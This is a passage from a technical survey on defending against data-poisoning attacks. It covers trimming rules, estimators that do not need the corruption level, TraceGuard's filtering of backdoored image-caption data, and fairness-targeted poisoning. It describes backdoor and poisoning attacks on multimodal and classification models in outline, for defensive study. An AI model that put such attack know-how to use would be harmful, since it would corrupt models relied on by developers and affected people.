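On warfarin data with 4% poison, the training loss had dropped by several orders of magnitude by the time TRIM had deleted 4%, and barely changed after that. The researchers scaled all inputs and labels to between 0 and 1 and set $t=0.001$, but values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about as well.

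As published, the rule deletes slightly too much because the first small change in loss comes one step after the kink. The main tests used six candidates between 0% and 14%, so one step was 2.8 percentage points. The rule also can't choose zero, because zero has no previous candidate to compare it with.

Those tests covered 26 datasets, seven kinds of regression model and poison fractions of up to 10%. For comparison, Müller and colleagues ran TRIM with a fixed guess of 14% poison, as a cautious defender might. iTrim gave a lower average test error, especially when the data held much less poison than that. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median model's dosing error from 8.49 to 11.07 and reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by 21%. After iTrim, the error was 8.51 and the median model predicted acceptable doses as often as before the attack. The dataset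 had 59 contributors, so 2% is about one contributor's share.

The attack in these tests used extreme labels, which fit very badly and make the kink easy to find. Genuine outliers can put the kink in the wrong place. In the example with ten numbers, the training error falls steeply through the third deletion, and the fourth lowers it only from 1.0 to 0.5. The kink comes at three deletions instead of two because the genuine 8 also fits badly. Poison that fits well, like the examples built to defeat loss-based defences in the SEVER experiments, might produce no kink.

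### Comparing answers at several assumed levels

Many robust estimators need only an upper limit on the poison fraction. A high limit is safe but makes the estimate less accurate, while a limit below the true fraction makes it unreliable. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to get almost the accuracy that the right limit would give, without knowing that limit.

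Let $x$ be the quantity to estimate, such as the mean of the clean data, and let $\alpha$ be the true poison fraction. Given an assumed upper limit $\beta$ on that fraction, the estimator returns $x_\beta$. This estimate is within a known distance $f(\beta)$ of $x$ if $\beta\ge\alpha$, where $f$ grows with $\beta$, but its error has no guaranteed bound if $\beta<\alpha$.

Jain and colleagues turn this into a puzzle about a lost item. A tracking device gives one location for each level of precision the owner asks for. Each location is as precise as promised, unless the owner asked for more precision than the device can deliver, and then it is meaningless. The owner doesn't know where that limit lies, but can see all the locations. To solve the puzzle:

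1. Run the estimator with each limit $\beta$ on a list.
2. Draw a ball of radius $f(\beta)$ around each estimate.
3. Start with the ball for the largest limit and add the others in order, for as long as all the balls share at least one point.
4. Return any point from the last shared region.

Suppose the true value is 2 and the poison fraction is 8%. On a line, the balls are intervals.

| Assumed limit | Estimate | $f(\beta)$ | Interval | Region shared so far |
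|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 to 3.4 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | none |

The 5% interval doesn't overlap the shared region, so the defender ignores it and returns a number between 1.4 and 3.4.

Every ball whose limit is at least $\alpha$ contains $x$, so these balls always share a point, and the defender can't stop before including all of them. The smallest of these balls therefore contains both $x$ and the returned point. Both are within $f(\beta)$ of that ball's centre, so they are at most $2f(\beta)$ apart, which is 2 here.

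The proof still holds if a meaningless estimate happens to be consistent with the others. If the 5% run had returned 3, the shared region would have shrunk to 2.5–3.4, which doesn't contain the true value, but every point in it is within 2 of the true value. The defender therefore gets a good estimate without learning the poison fraction.

No method can guarantee a factor below 2. Finding a point that several balls share can be hard in many dimensions, so Jain and colleagues also give a version that needs only the distances between estimates. It returns the estimate with the smallest $\beta$ that is within $f(\beta)+f(\beta')$ of the estimate for every larger limit $\beta'$. In the table, that estimate is 2.4. This version has a weaker guarantee of $3f$ instead of $2f$.

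The list of limits can be short. The defender starts with the largest fraction the estimator can handle and repeatedly divides it by a constant. Going from 40% to 0.1% takes 10 runs when dividing by 2 and 64 when dividing by 1.1. With 1.1, the smallest limit that is not below the true fraction is at most 1.1 times that fraction, unless the true fraction is below the last limit on the list.

Choosing the amount this way loses much less accuracy than guessing cautiously. For the mean of bell-shaped data in many dimensions, the best-known guarantees give an error proportional to $\beta\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the assumed limit on the poisoned fraction. If the true fraction is 1% and the defender assumes 40%, the guaranteed error is about 18 times what the correct limit would give. With the distance-based version and steps of 1.1, it is about 3.3 times that error.

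Some estimators may not need an accurate estimate of the contamination level. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) fixed the assumed level and varied the true one. The gap between them had little effect on the best estimators as long as the assumed level was no lower than the true one. Simple trimming was more sensitive to the gap. On clean data, methods that always delete the assumed share of points became much less accurate as that share grew.

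The theorem covers the estimation of means, distributions and similar quantities. Jain and colleagues leave regression and gradient descent as open problems. To apply their method to a trimmed classifier, the defender would need a known function $f$ that bounds how far each retrained model can be from the right one, but no such function is available for most classifiers.

### Finding a break in the data

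A defender can also rank the examples by suspicion and look for the point where the suspicious ones seem to end. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) trained a classifier on the poisoned data and recorded the probability it gave to each example's own label. They sorted these probabilities from low to high, deleted the examples before the steepest rise, retrained and repeated the process.

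On seven small datasets with 10% poison, the method deleted an average of 9.2% of the data. This was close to the true fraction partly because two errors nearly cancelled. The method missed poison amounting to 2.2% of the data, more than a fifth of all the poison, and deleted clean examples amounting to 1.6%. Accuracy still rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 96% before the attack. With no poison, the method deleted 1.9% of the data and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

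### How TraceGuard sets its cut-off

TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images by Li and colleagues, combines several rankings. A small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, and the researchers expected this to leave shared patterns. They measure six features with public image and text models. For example, one feature is high when a caption contains a phrase that many other captions repeat, and another when removing a phrase would make a caption more like those of similar images. The filter then works as follows:

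1. Combine the features into five rankings, each from most to least suspicious.
2. Give each example an agreement count $a_i$, the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%.
3. Choose as the base ranking the one whose top examples most often rank highly in the others as well.
4. For each fraction $p$ on a fixed list from 1% to 70%, take the top $p$ of the base ranking. Its contrast $c$ is the average agreement count inside this set minus the average outside it.
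5. Among the sets with a contrast of at least 1, choose the one with the highest $p(c-2)$. If there are none, choose the top 1%.
6. Look for phrases that are common in this set but rare in the dataset, or for a sharp drop in a feature's values after the first few examples. Either one can suggest an alternative set. Delete the eligible alternative with the highest contrast, or the original set if there is none.

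The agreement counts always average about 0.5, because each of the five rankings has 10% of the examples in its top 10%. This table shows step 5 for four fractions, using invented counts.

| Top share $p$ | Average count inside | Contrast $c$ | $p(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 4.04 | 0.020 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.63 | −0.075 |

The rule chooses 5% even though the top 1% has a higher contrast, because multiplying by $p$ favours larger sets. Subtracting 2 stops the rule from adding many examples on which the rankings barely agree. A set containing more than a quarter of the data can't have a contrast above 2, so larger deletions normally come from phrase matching in step 6. The rule always deletes some examples.

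### Adaptive deletion compared with a fixed 5%

Li and colleagues used the same TraceGuard settings for all 19 attack configurations, and the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It never removed less than 90% of the poisoned examples, but in one configuration it removed 16.2% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed an average of 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Against models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations and at most 10% in 17. One of those 17 is weak evidence for the filter, because the attack succeeded only 0.02% of the time before filtering.

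They also compared TraceGuard with a rule that always deletes 5%. The table gives attack success rates from one training run each.

| Attack | No deletion | Fixed 5% | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 0.9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.3% | 68.5% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

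These large differences aren't all due to the amount deleted. TraceGuard also deleted 5% of the data for BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, so it must have done better in those cases by choosing different examples. For MP-Nav, the initial set from step 5 contained only 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data. The final set contained all the poison and 4.4% of the clean data.

A test with more poison better isolates the effect of the amount removed. When BadCLIP++ examples made up 20% of the dataset, deleting 5% of the data could remove at most a quarter of them, and the attack success rate stayed at 97.6%. TraceGuard deleted 20.07% of the data, including all the poison, and the rate fell to 4.0%.

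Even knowing the true poison fraction isn't always enough to find the poison. In a test of an attack called TokenSwap with 50% poison, Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with a cut-off that deleted exactly the true fraction from the top of the base ranking. Both deleted half the data, but TraceGuard removed 92.1% of the poison and left an attack success rate of 4.4%, while the known-fraction cut-off removed only 50.8% and left a rate of 20.3%. The known-fraction cut-off did better against Concept-Guided Backdoor at 20% poison, reducing the attack success rate to 0.01%. TraceGuard removed 3.4% of that poison and left a rate of 90.4%.

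### Where TraceGuard missed the poison

TraceGuard caught none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four nonzero rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested. It still deleted 10% of each dataset, so the defender lost clean data and got no protection. This failure is serious because a real attacker may well control less than 5% of the data.

A low poison rate doesn't fully explain why TraceGuard sometimes misses BadCLIP++ examples, since it caught all of them in the main comparison, where they made up only about 0.3% of the data. The other examples in the dataset also matter, because TraceGuard ranks each example against the rest. In a dataset that contained BadCLIP++ and one other attack, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ examples but only 4.7% of the other attack's examples. In two datasets with four attacks each, it caught at most 0.7% of the BadCLIP++ examples and at least 90% of the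 other attacks' examples. The public model matters too. TraceGuard caught 100% of the BadCLIP++ examples with one alternative image and text model and 1% with another.

ToxicTextCLIP is the attack that still worked after TraceGuard removed 91% of its poison. Its success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. To find out why, Li and colleagues repeated the attack and trained models after different deletions.

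| Examples deleted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| TraceGuard's full selection | 91.7% |
| Only the poison TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Only random clean examples | 94.4% |

Deleting only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard caught made almost no difference to the attack success rate, so the remaining 9% or so of the poison was enough to keep the attack working. The success rate was higher when the clean examples that TraceGuard had flagged were also deleted. This may be because deleting them made the surviving poison a larger share of the data, but these are single training runs and the size of the effect is uncertain.

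### Needless deletion from clean data

TraceGuard also deletes data when none of it is poisoned, and the amount varies by source. Li and colleagues ran it on clean examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. It deleted 5% of the CC3M examples, 10% of the COCO training examples and 5% of the COCO validation examples.

They then mixed equal numbers of examples from these three sources and a fourth, CIRR. TraceGuard deleted 20% of the mixture overall, but 41% of the CC3M examples, 26% of the CIRR examples, and 6–7% of the examples from each part of COCO. CC3M's share of the data therefore fell from 25% to about 18%, although none of the data was poisoned. Large training sets usually combine many sources, so the result for the mixture is probably the better guide to what a developer would lose.

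Agreement among features doesn't prevent these mistakes. In the CC3M test, TraceGuard deleted 43% of the clean examples that were in the top 10% on at least three features. Some genuine captions are unusual in several ways. The rankings are also relative, so every dataset has a top 10%, however ordinary its contents.

Deleting poisoned data, like deleting clean data, can lower performance. With MP-Nav, filtering lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.3% to 74.5%, but deleting only the poison that TraceGuard had caught lowered it further, to 69.7%. The model had apparently also learned something useful for the ordinary task from the poisoned examples.

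### Why some assumption about clean data is unavoidable

Suppose 90% of the values in a dataset are 0 and 10% are 10. An attacker may have added the 10s to clean data that was all 0, or there may have been no attack and the 10s are rare but genuine. The right estimate of the mean is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Any rule that uses only these values must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Jain and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no estimator can do well when both the poison fraction and the spread of the clean data are unknown.

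A defender who knows the spread of the clean data can use it instead of the budget to decide when to stop deleting, as SEVER's full algorithm does. In the example with ten numbers, the spread of the clean values, measured as their average squared distance from their mean, is 6.0. The defender can keep deleting the value furthest from the mean until the spread falls to 6.0, which happens after two deletions.

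Each approach in this section makes its own assumption in place of the budget.

| Approach | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Testing amounts on validation data | The validation data are clean and show the damage |
| Penalised trimming | The examples the classifier gets wrong are the ones to delete |
| iTrim | Poison fits much worse than clean data, with a clear gap between them |
| Comparing several assumed levels | The estimator's error limit $f$ is correct, which depends on how the clean data are distributed |
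| TraceGuard | Poison ranks highly on several features, and clean data rarely do |

A defence can fail even with the correct budget if another of its assumptions is wrong. Anderson and Phillips tested a filter that deletes points until the data are no more spread out in any direction than clean data should be. The original threshold was designed for data with many more examples than dimensions. They gave the filter the true corruption level and ran it on corrupted data with 500 examples and 500 dimensions, a size at which even clean data exceed the threshold. Its average error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary mean with no defence. Raising the threshold to suit the small sample reduced the error to 1.1.

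## Can trimming restore fairness after an attack?

Chhabra and colleagues tested trimming against two attacks on fairness. In five of six cases, the trimmed model had a smaller demographic parity gap than the attacked one. The result is promising but hard to interpret, because the attacks had widened the gap in only two of the six cases.

### How an attack can widen a gap without lowering accuracy

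A small group has little effect on overall accuracy, but its approval rate is one of the two compared in the parity gap. Suppose a lender judges 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority, and approves half of each group. An attack then turns 20 of the minority's approvals into refusals. The minority's approval rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the parity gap grows from 0 to 0.2. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points if all 20 would have repaid, and doesn't change if 10 would have repaid and 10 would have defaulted.

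Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, designed anchoring attacks to produce this kind of change. The attacker targets an advantaged person with an unfavourable label and a disadvantaged person with a favourable one, then places poisoned examples near each target, in the same group but with the opposite label. A model trained on these data approves more people like the first target and refuses more people like the second. The attacker either picks the targets at random or, in the non-random version, picks those with the most near neighbours of the same group and label, so that the poison affects as many people as possible.

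Mehrabi and colleagues also built an attack that uses influence functions to move the poisoned examples to where they do the most harm. It widened the fairness gaps more than any other attack they tested. Chhabra and colleagues' defence also uses influence functions, but they tested trimming only against the two anchoring attacks.

*Adversarial Bias*, from November 2025, describes an attack that tries to make a model decide by group membership alone. The attacker trains a stand-in model and looks for advantaged people it refuses and disadvantaged people it approves. The attacker copies some of these records, labels the advantaged people as approved and the disadvantaged people as refused, retrains the stand-in with the copies, and repeats. The paper also proves that for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, enough poison of this general kind makes group membership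 decide every prediction.

The table compares this attack with random anchoring, both against logistic regression, when the attacker adds as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones. The attacker generates 100 candidate sets of poison and keeps one. The datasets cover credit risk (German), cocaine use (Drug) and reoffending (COMPAS), and the groups are men and women. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in the parity gap.

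| Attack | German | Drug | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | +2.5, −0.013 | −5.7, +0.184 | −0.3, +0.155 |
| Random anchoring, chosen for unfairness | −6.5, +0.372 | −14.5, +0.385 | −13.4, +0.608 |
| 2025 attack | −23.5, +0.782 | −24.4, +0.787 | −28.1, +0.768 |

The first COMPAS result is the clearest case of hidden harm, since the gap grew by 0.155 while accuracy barely changed. The 2025 attack damaged fairness far more, but at this budget a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed it. Anchoring attacks are also unreliable. On German, the gap narrowed slightly or widened a lot depending on the choice of candidate, and with decision trees on COMPAS, every version of the attack narrowed the gap.

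### The trimming experiment

Chhabra and colleagues used the same three datasets and poisoned 10% of the training data. They then applied their trimming algorithm, which deletes the examples whose influence scores suggest they widen the gap on the validation set. They set it to delete about 10% of the training data. In the table, the sign of the gap shows which group the model favours.

| Training data | German: gap, accuracy | COMPAS: gap, accuracy | Drug: gap, accuracy |
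|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.117, 67.0% | −0.281, 65.2% | 0.371, 66.8% |
| Random attack | −0.029, 65.5% | −0.060, 63.0% | 0.225, 65.7% |
| Random attack, trimmed | 0.000, 65.0% | −0.082, 64.3% | 0.090, 61.6% |
| Non-random attack | 0.268, 66.5% | 0.168, 65.2% | 0.501, 66.5% |
| Non-random attack, trimmed | 0.005, 65.0% | 0.048, 65.4% | 0.142, 65.7% |

The best evidence for trimming comes from the non-random attack on German and Drug, the two cases where the attack made the model less fair. Trimming reduced both gaps to well below their original size, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on German and 0.8 on Drug. On COMPAS, the non-random attack reversed the direction of the bias but left a smaller gap than before. Trimming reduced that gap further and slightly raised accuracy.

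The random attack moved all three gaps closer to zero, so trimming had little new unfairness to repair. Trimming then widened the gap on COMPAS from 0.060 to 0.082. On Drug it narrowed the gap, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points, the largest loss in the table. A determined attacker would generate many candidate sets of poisoned examples and discard the ones that made the model fairer.

The German results need particular caution. About 70% of the people in that dataset have the same label, so a model that gave everyone that label would be about 70% accurate and have a gap of zero. Both trimmed models were 65% accurate, with gaps of 0.000 and 0.005. They may have become fairer by losing much of their ability to tell applicants apart, and this can't be ruled out from the published figures. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so if a fifth of them formed the test set, the fall in accuracy from 66.5%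 to 65.0% means three fewer people were classified correctly.

### How much of the improvement was repair?

On the Drug dataset, the non-random attack widened the gap by 0.130, from 0.371 to 0.501. Trimming narrowed it by 0.359, so more than 60% of the reduction was beyond what was needed to undo the attack. On the German dataset, trimming narrowed the gap by 0.263, when 0.151 would have been enough to undo the attack.

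The attacked models were therefore fairer after trimming than models trained on the original data. To separate repair from trimming's general effect on fairness, Chhabra and colleagues would have needed to train a model on clean data trimmed in the same way. If that model's gap on Drug were also about 0.14, trimming would have made the attacked model as fair as the clean one. If its gap were close to zero, some of the attack's effect would have remained after trimming.

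The amount trimmed was about equal to the poisoning budget, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a defender misjudges the attack's size, for example by trimming 10% of the data when the attacker controls 2% or 30%.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment independently, and later work on related defences gives mixed results. *Fairis* (2026) describes a defence for collaborative training that gives less weight to participants who seem to make the shared model unfair. In a test with one attacker among three participants, it lowered the honest participants' unfairness on German credit data from 0.390 to 0.364. An existing method that nearly removed the attacker lowered it further, to 0.333. On Taiwanese credit data, *Fairis* cut the attacker's weight by 77%, but unfairness stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method because the data were already unbalanced, which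 removing the attacker's influence can't fix.

Attackers can also target influence scores. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) studies a defender who uses these scores to reweight training data for fairness. An attacker who controls the model that produces the scores can distort them to make the final model less fair. A company that pays an outside firm to compute its scores would be exposed to this attack.

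### Trimming by loss can remove the group that needs protection

Trimming for accuracy can make a model less fair. Roh, Whang and colleagues (*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, 2021) divided COMPAS into four parts by label and gender. The smallest part had the highest loss throughout training because the model had few examples to learn from. A defender who deletes high-loss examples therefore deletes most heavily from this part, which is already too small.

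Trimming can make a model more accurate after an attack but less fair. In a test of Shen and Sanghavi's method with 10% of the labels flipped, trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%. But equalised odds disparity, which measures how differently the model treats groups of people with the same true label, grew from 0.123 to 0.145.

A fairness constraint alone doesn't solve the problem either. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which five men and five women apply for loans. Before the attack, a model that must approve men and women at equal rates is right about eight of the ten. The attacker then flips the labels of two men who would have repaid. Trained on the altered labels, the model still approves men and women at equal rates, but it is right about only six.

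### Defences that aim for both accuracy and fairness

Three other defences consider group membership and data quality together. Each needs different information, and only two of them delete examples or leave them out of training.

| Defence | Treatment of suspect examples | Group membership needed for | Clean validation set | Poisoning budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhabra and colleagues' trimming | Deletes them | Validation examples | Yes | Not needed, but someone must set a cap |
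| Robust Fair Classification | Deletes them | Training and validation examples | Yes | Not needed, but someone must set the number of rounds |
| Fair and robust sample selection | Leaves them out | Training examples | No | Needed, or estimated by cross-validation |
| FR-Train | Reduces their weight | Training and validation examples | Yes | Not needed |

#### Robust Fair Classification

*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents F-Attack, an attack on models that must satisfy a fairness constraint. F-Attack adds the examples that are hardest for a fair model to fit, so the model loses accuracy, fairness or both. These examples look relatively ordinary for their class, which helps them get past general defences such as SEVER. They look more unusual when compared only with examples from the same class and demographic group.

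Robust Fair Classification uses this difference. Each round works as follows:

1. Divide the training data by class and group.
2. In each part, find the direction in which the examples vary most, and score each example by how far it lies along that direction from the part's average.
3. Mark the 10% of examples at each end as two candidate sets for deletion.
4. Retrain a fair model without each candidate set in turn, and measure it on a clean validation set.
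5. Delete the candidate set whose removal gives the best result.

With two classes and two groups, a round takes eight training runs. The validation score combines both aims:

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}-3\sum_j \max(g_j-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $g_j$ is the unfairness towards group $j$ and $\tau$ is the most unfairness the defender will tolerate. If a deletion raises accuracy by 2 points but pushes one group's unfairness 0.01 further above $\tau$, the score falls and the defender prefers a different deletion.

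Xu and colleagues also analysed when the scores identify poison. Suppose there are $K$ clean examples for every poisoned one, and the centre of the poison lies $\gamma$ standard deviations from the centre of the clean data. If the clean data follow a bell-shaped distribution, the poison has higher squared scores on average whenever

$$\gamma^2>\frac{(K+1)^2}{K-1}$$

This helps explain why it makes sense to search each group separately. An attacker who concentrates on a small group makes the poison a larger share of that group's data, and so easier to find there. With 100 poisoned examples among 9,900 clean ones, the poison would have to lie more than 10 standard deviations away to be found. If all 100 are in a group with 400 clean examples, 2.9 standard deviations is enough.

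The next table gives results on Adult, a set of census records, with poison equal to 15% of the clean data. The gap here is the difference between men and women in the share of truly positive cases that the model classifies as positive.

| Attack | No defence: accuracy, gap | SEVER | Robust Fair Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 0.037 | 81.2%, 0.040 | 81.1%, 0.041 |
| F-Attack, poison recorded as women | 68.6%, 0.047 | 76.5%, 0.048 | 80.0%, 0.037 |
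| F-Attack, poison recorded as men | 77.5%, 0.221 | 75.5%, 0.091 | 79.5%, 0.053 |

The first row shows the defence's effect without an attack, a comparison missing from Chhabra and colleagues' table. The defence lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and left fairness almost unchanged, so the large improvement in the last row comes mostly from undoing the attack's damage. The fairness constraint probably makes this comparison clearer, because the original model was already close to fair. On COMPAS, the benefits were smaller. In one test with 15% poison, the defence raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.5%, but the fairness gap grew from 0.140 to 0.153.

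#### Fair and robust sample selection

Roh and colleagues' 2021 method starts from Shen and Sanghavi's rule but limits how much of each class can come from each group. Finding the best selection under these limits is computationally intractable in general, so the method uses a faster approximation. It goes through the examples from lowest to highest loss and keeps each one unless that would break a limit. After each pass through the data, it raises the limit for a group that the model serves badly. It also gives extra weight to any group that still has too few examples.

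Sample selection works without trusted data, but it left accuracy low on COMPAS. When the attacker flipped labels in one group, the undefended model had an accuracy of 51.3% and a parity disparity of 0.648, which is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. Sample selection reduced the disparity to 0.024 but raised accuracy only to 52.1%. In the version of COMPAS used in *Adversarial Bias*, about 55% of people have the same label, so a model that gave everyone that label would probably have done at least as well on both measures. Sample selection did better on synthetic data, where it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 72.0% and cut the disparity from 0.300 to 0.039.

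#### FR-Train

FR-Train trains a classifier alongside two other networks. One is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's prediction, and the classifier is trained to make this impossible. The other is trained to distinguish training examples, paired with the classifier's predictions, from trusted validation examples with their real labels. If poisoned data has distorted the classifier, its predictions won't match the pattern in the trusted data. The second network's output is also used to weight the training examples, so those resembling the trusted data count for more.

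In a test on COMPAS with 10% poison, the researchers compared how often two groups received positive predictions. They measured fairness by dividing the lower rate by the higher one, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Ordinary logistic regression had a ratio of 0.454 and an accuracy of 63.1%. A method that considered only fairness had a ratio of 0.813, but its accuracy was 57.0%. FR-Train had a ratio of 0.846 with an accuracy of 67.0%, almost the same as without poison. It used a validation set equal to 5% of the training data, which the researchers built by paying online workers to label examples.

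In the later comparison on COMPAS, with labels flipped in one group, FR-Train was 59.7% accurate and sample selection was 52.1% accurate. Roh and colleagues suspect that FR-Train did better because of the trusted data.

### Why small groups are easier to harm

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee a fair model from corrupted data alone. In the paper's setting, the attacker gains control of each training example with probability $\alpha$ and can replace the controlled examples with anything.

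The proof compares two worlds. Suppose a lender sees two rare kinds of applicant, A and B. In the first world, the As are minority members who repay and the Bs are majority members who default. In the second, the reverse is true. The attacker adds false records so that, in either world, half of the As and half of the Bs appear to be minority members who repay, and the rest appear to be majority members who default. The lender then sees the same data in both worlds and has to choose which kind to approve. Whichever kind it chooses, in one of the worlds it refuses the minority members who repay and approves the majority members who default, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help.

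A second theorem covers an attack that leaves no trace in accuracy. Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population. There are learning problems in which, with probability at least one half, the attacker can force any method to return a model with the best possible accuracy but a parity gap that exceeds the achievable one by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\,1\right\}$$

The group's size matters because the attacker can put all the false records in one group. If 1% of 10,000 records are false and the group has about 200 genuine members, the false records make up a third of the group's data. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that corruption can change a fixed model's apparent approval rate for a group with population share $r$ by at most

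$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}$$

The table gives both quantities when the attacker controls 1% of the data.

| Smaller group's share | Extra gap an attacker can force in the worst case | Largest change in the group's apparent approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.67 |

These limits describe worst cases, and many real problems will be easier. A model that approves everyone is perfectly fair whatever the attacker does, so the theorems can't apply to every set of models. Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that, on large datasets, minimising error plus a fixed multiple of the parity gap comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result, without requiring the poisoning budget $\alpha$. Knowing $\alpha$ would therefore improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor in this setting.

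Blum and colleagues found that making some decisions at random can reduce the loss of accuracy. Their classifier ignores the model with a chosen probability and approves or refuses the person by chance. This can correct a group's apparent approval rate while reducing accuracy only in proportion to $\alpha$. In the 2% group, correcting a distortion of 0.34 would mean deciding at random for roughly a third of its members, or less than 1% of the whole population. For equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, the loss can grow with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is 10% when $\alpha$ is 1%, up to a constant factor. The guarantee applies to fairness as measured on the corrupted data, so the model may still treat the groups differently in practice. People who receive random decisions may also object to this idea of fairness.

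The impossibility results apply to sample selection, which uses only the corrupted data. The other three defences also use a trusted validation set. If that set contains enough As and Bs, the defender can see which of them repay and so tell the two worlds apart.

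## What if the validation data are few, unrepresentative or poisoned?

A defender can use a trusted validation set to settle questions that the training data can't, but only if the set is clean and contains enough relevant examples. A defender who trims training data to improve test performance has to trust the validation set instead of the training set, because the validation set determines which examples look harmful and how many deletions look worthwhile.

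Relying on a trusted validation set is usually worthwhile, since checking 500 validation examples is easier than checking 50,000 training examples. But each validation example matters more. In Chhabra and colleagues' method, the gradient of every validation example enters the influence score of every training example. A bad example in a validation set of 500 has 100 times as much weight in the validation average as one in a training set of 50,000 has in the training average.

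Some defences depend on trusted data less obviously, because it was used to choose their settings. In *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues tested a defence that compares each example's label with its neighbours' labels. On handwritten digits under the strongest attack, a linear classifier was 95.4% accurate when the defence used 10 neighbours and 84.6% when it used three. The recommendation to use 10 came from tests on a clean validation set.

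### Too few examples

If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $m$ examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

With 400 examples and an accuracy of 80%, this is 2 percentage points. Halving it takes 1,600 examples.

Choosing the best of many deletions also overstates the gain. Suppose a defender tries 20 deletions, none of which helps. Each one changes the model's predictions on 20 of the 400 validation examples, and each change is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one. The net effect, like that of 20 coin tosses, is typically a gain or loss of about 4.5 examples, or 1.1 percentage points. If the deletions' results are independent of one another, the best of the 20 will seem to raise accuracy by about 2 points on average. With 100 deletions, the false gain is about 2.8 points.

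Influence scores add to the problem because the defender scores every training example against the same validation set and deletes those with the worst scores. Even a single trimmed model therefore results from thousands of comparisons with that set.

The usual remedy is to divide the trusted examples into a validation set and a final test set. The defender uses the validation set to score examples and choose the trimming amount, then measures the chosen model once on the test set. In the coin-toss example, the winning deletion would show an average gain of zero on the test set. Any single result would still be noisy, but it would no longer be biased upwards. If the defender dislikes the result and tries other deletions, the test set becomes a second validation set.

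Ranking examples may take less trusted data than measuring accuracy. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes using influence scores to find biased labels in preference data used to train language models. Detection stopped improving at about 50 validation examples for a bias towards long answers, and at about 100 for a bias towards telling users what they want to hear. Each of these biases probably affects many labels in a similar way, which makes it easier to find than scattered faults. The defender would still need more validation examples to decide how much to delete.

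### Unrepresentative examples

Overall validation accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls sharply for a small group. Suppose 20 of the 400 validation examples come from a small group. The original model gets 16 of these and 304 of the other 380 right, so it is 80% accurate on both. Trimming removes many of the group's rare training examples, and the new model gets 10 of the 20 and 312 of the other 380 right. Overall accuracy rises to 80.5%, but the group's accuracy falls to 50%.

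If the validation set contains no one from a group, the defender can't detect from it whether trimming has made the model worse for that group. Trimming by influence scores may even cause this harm, because a training example that helps only the missing group has no measured benefit and may be removed.

Deletion falls more heavily on rare classes in at least one defence, BaDLoss, from *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*. On a set of German road signs with 43 classes of unequal size, it deleted 25.5% of the clean examples in the most common tenth of classes and 52.5% in the rarest tenth. The rarest classes started with about 140 examples each, so this would leave them with fewer than 70. Overall accuracy was still 94.8%, compared with 97.1% without the defence. The researchers suspect that the model's loss on rare classes is erratic, which makes their examples look poisoned.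 They suggest including a fixed number of trusted examples from every class, but didn't test this.

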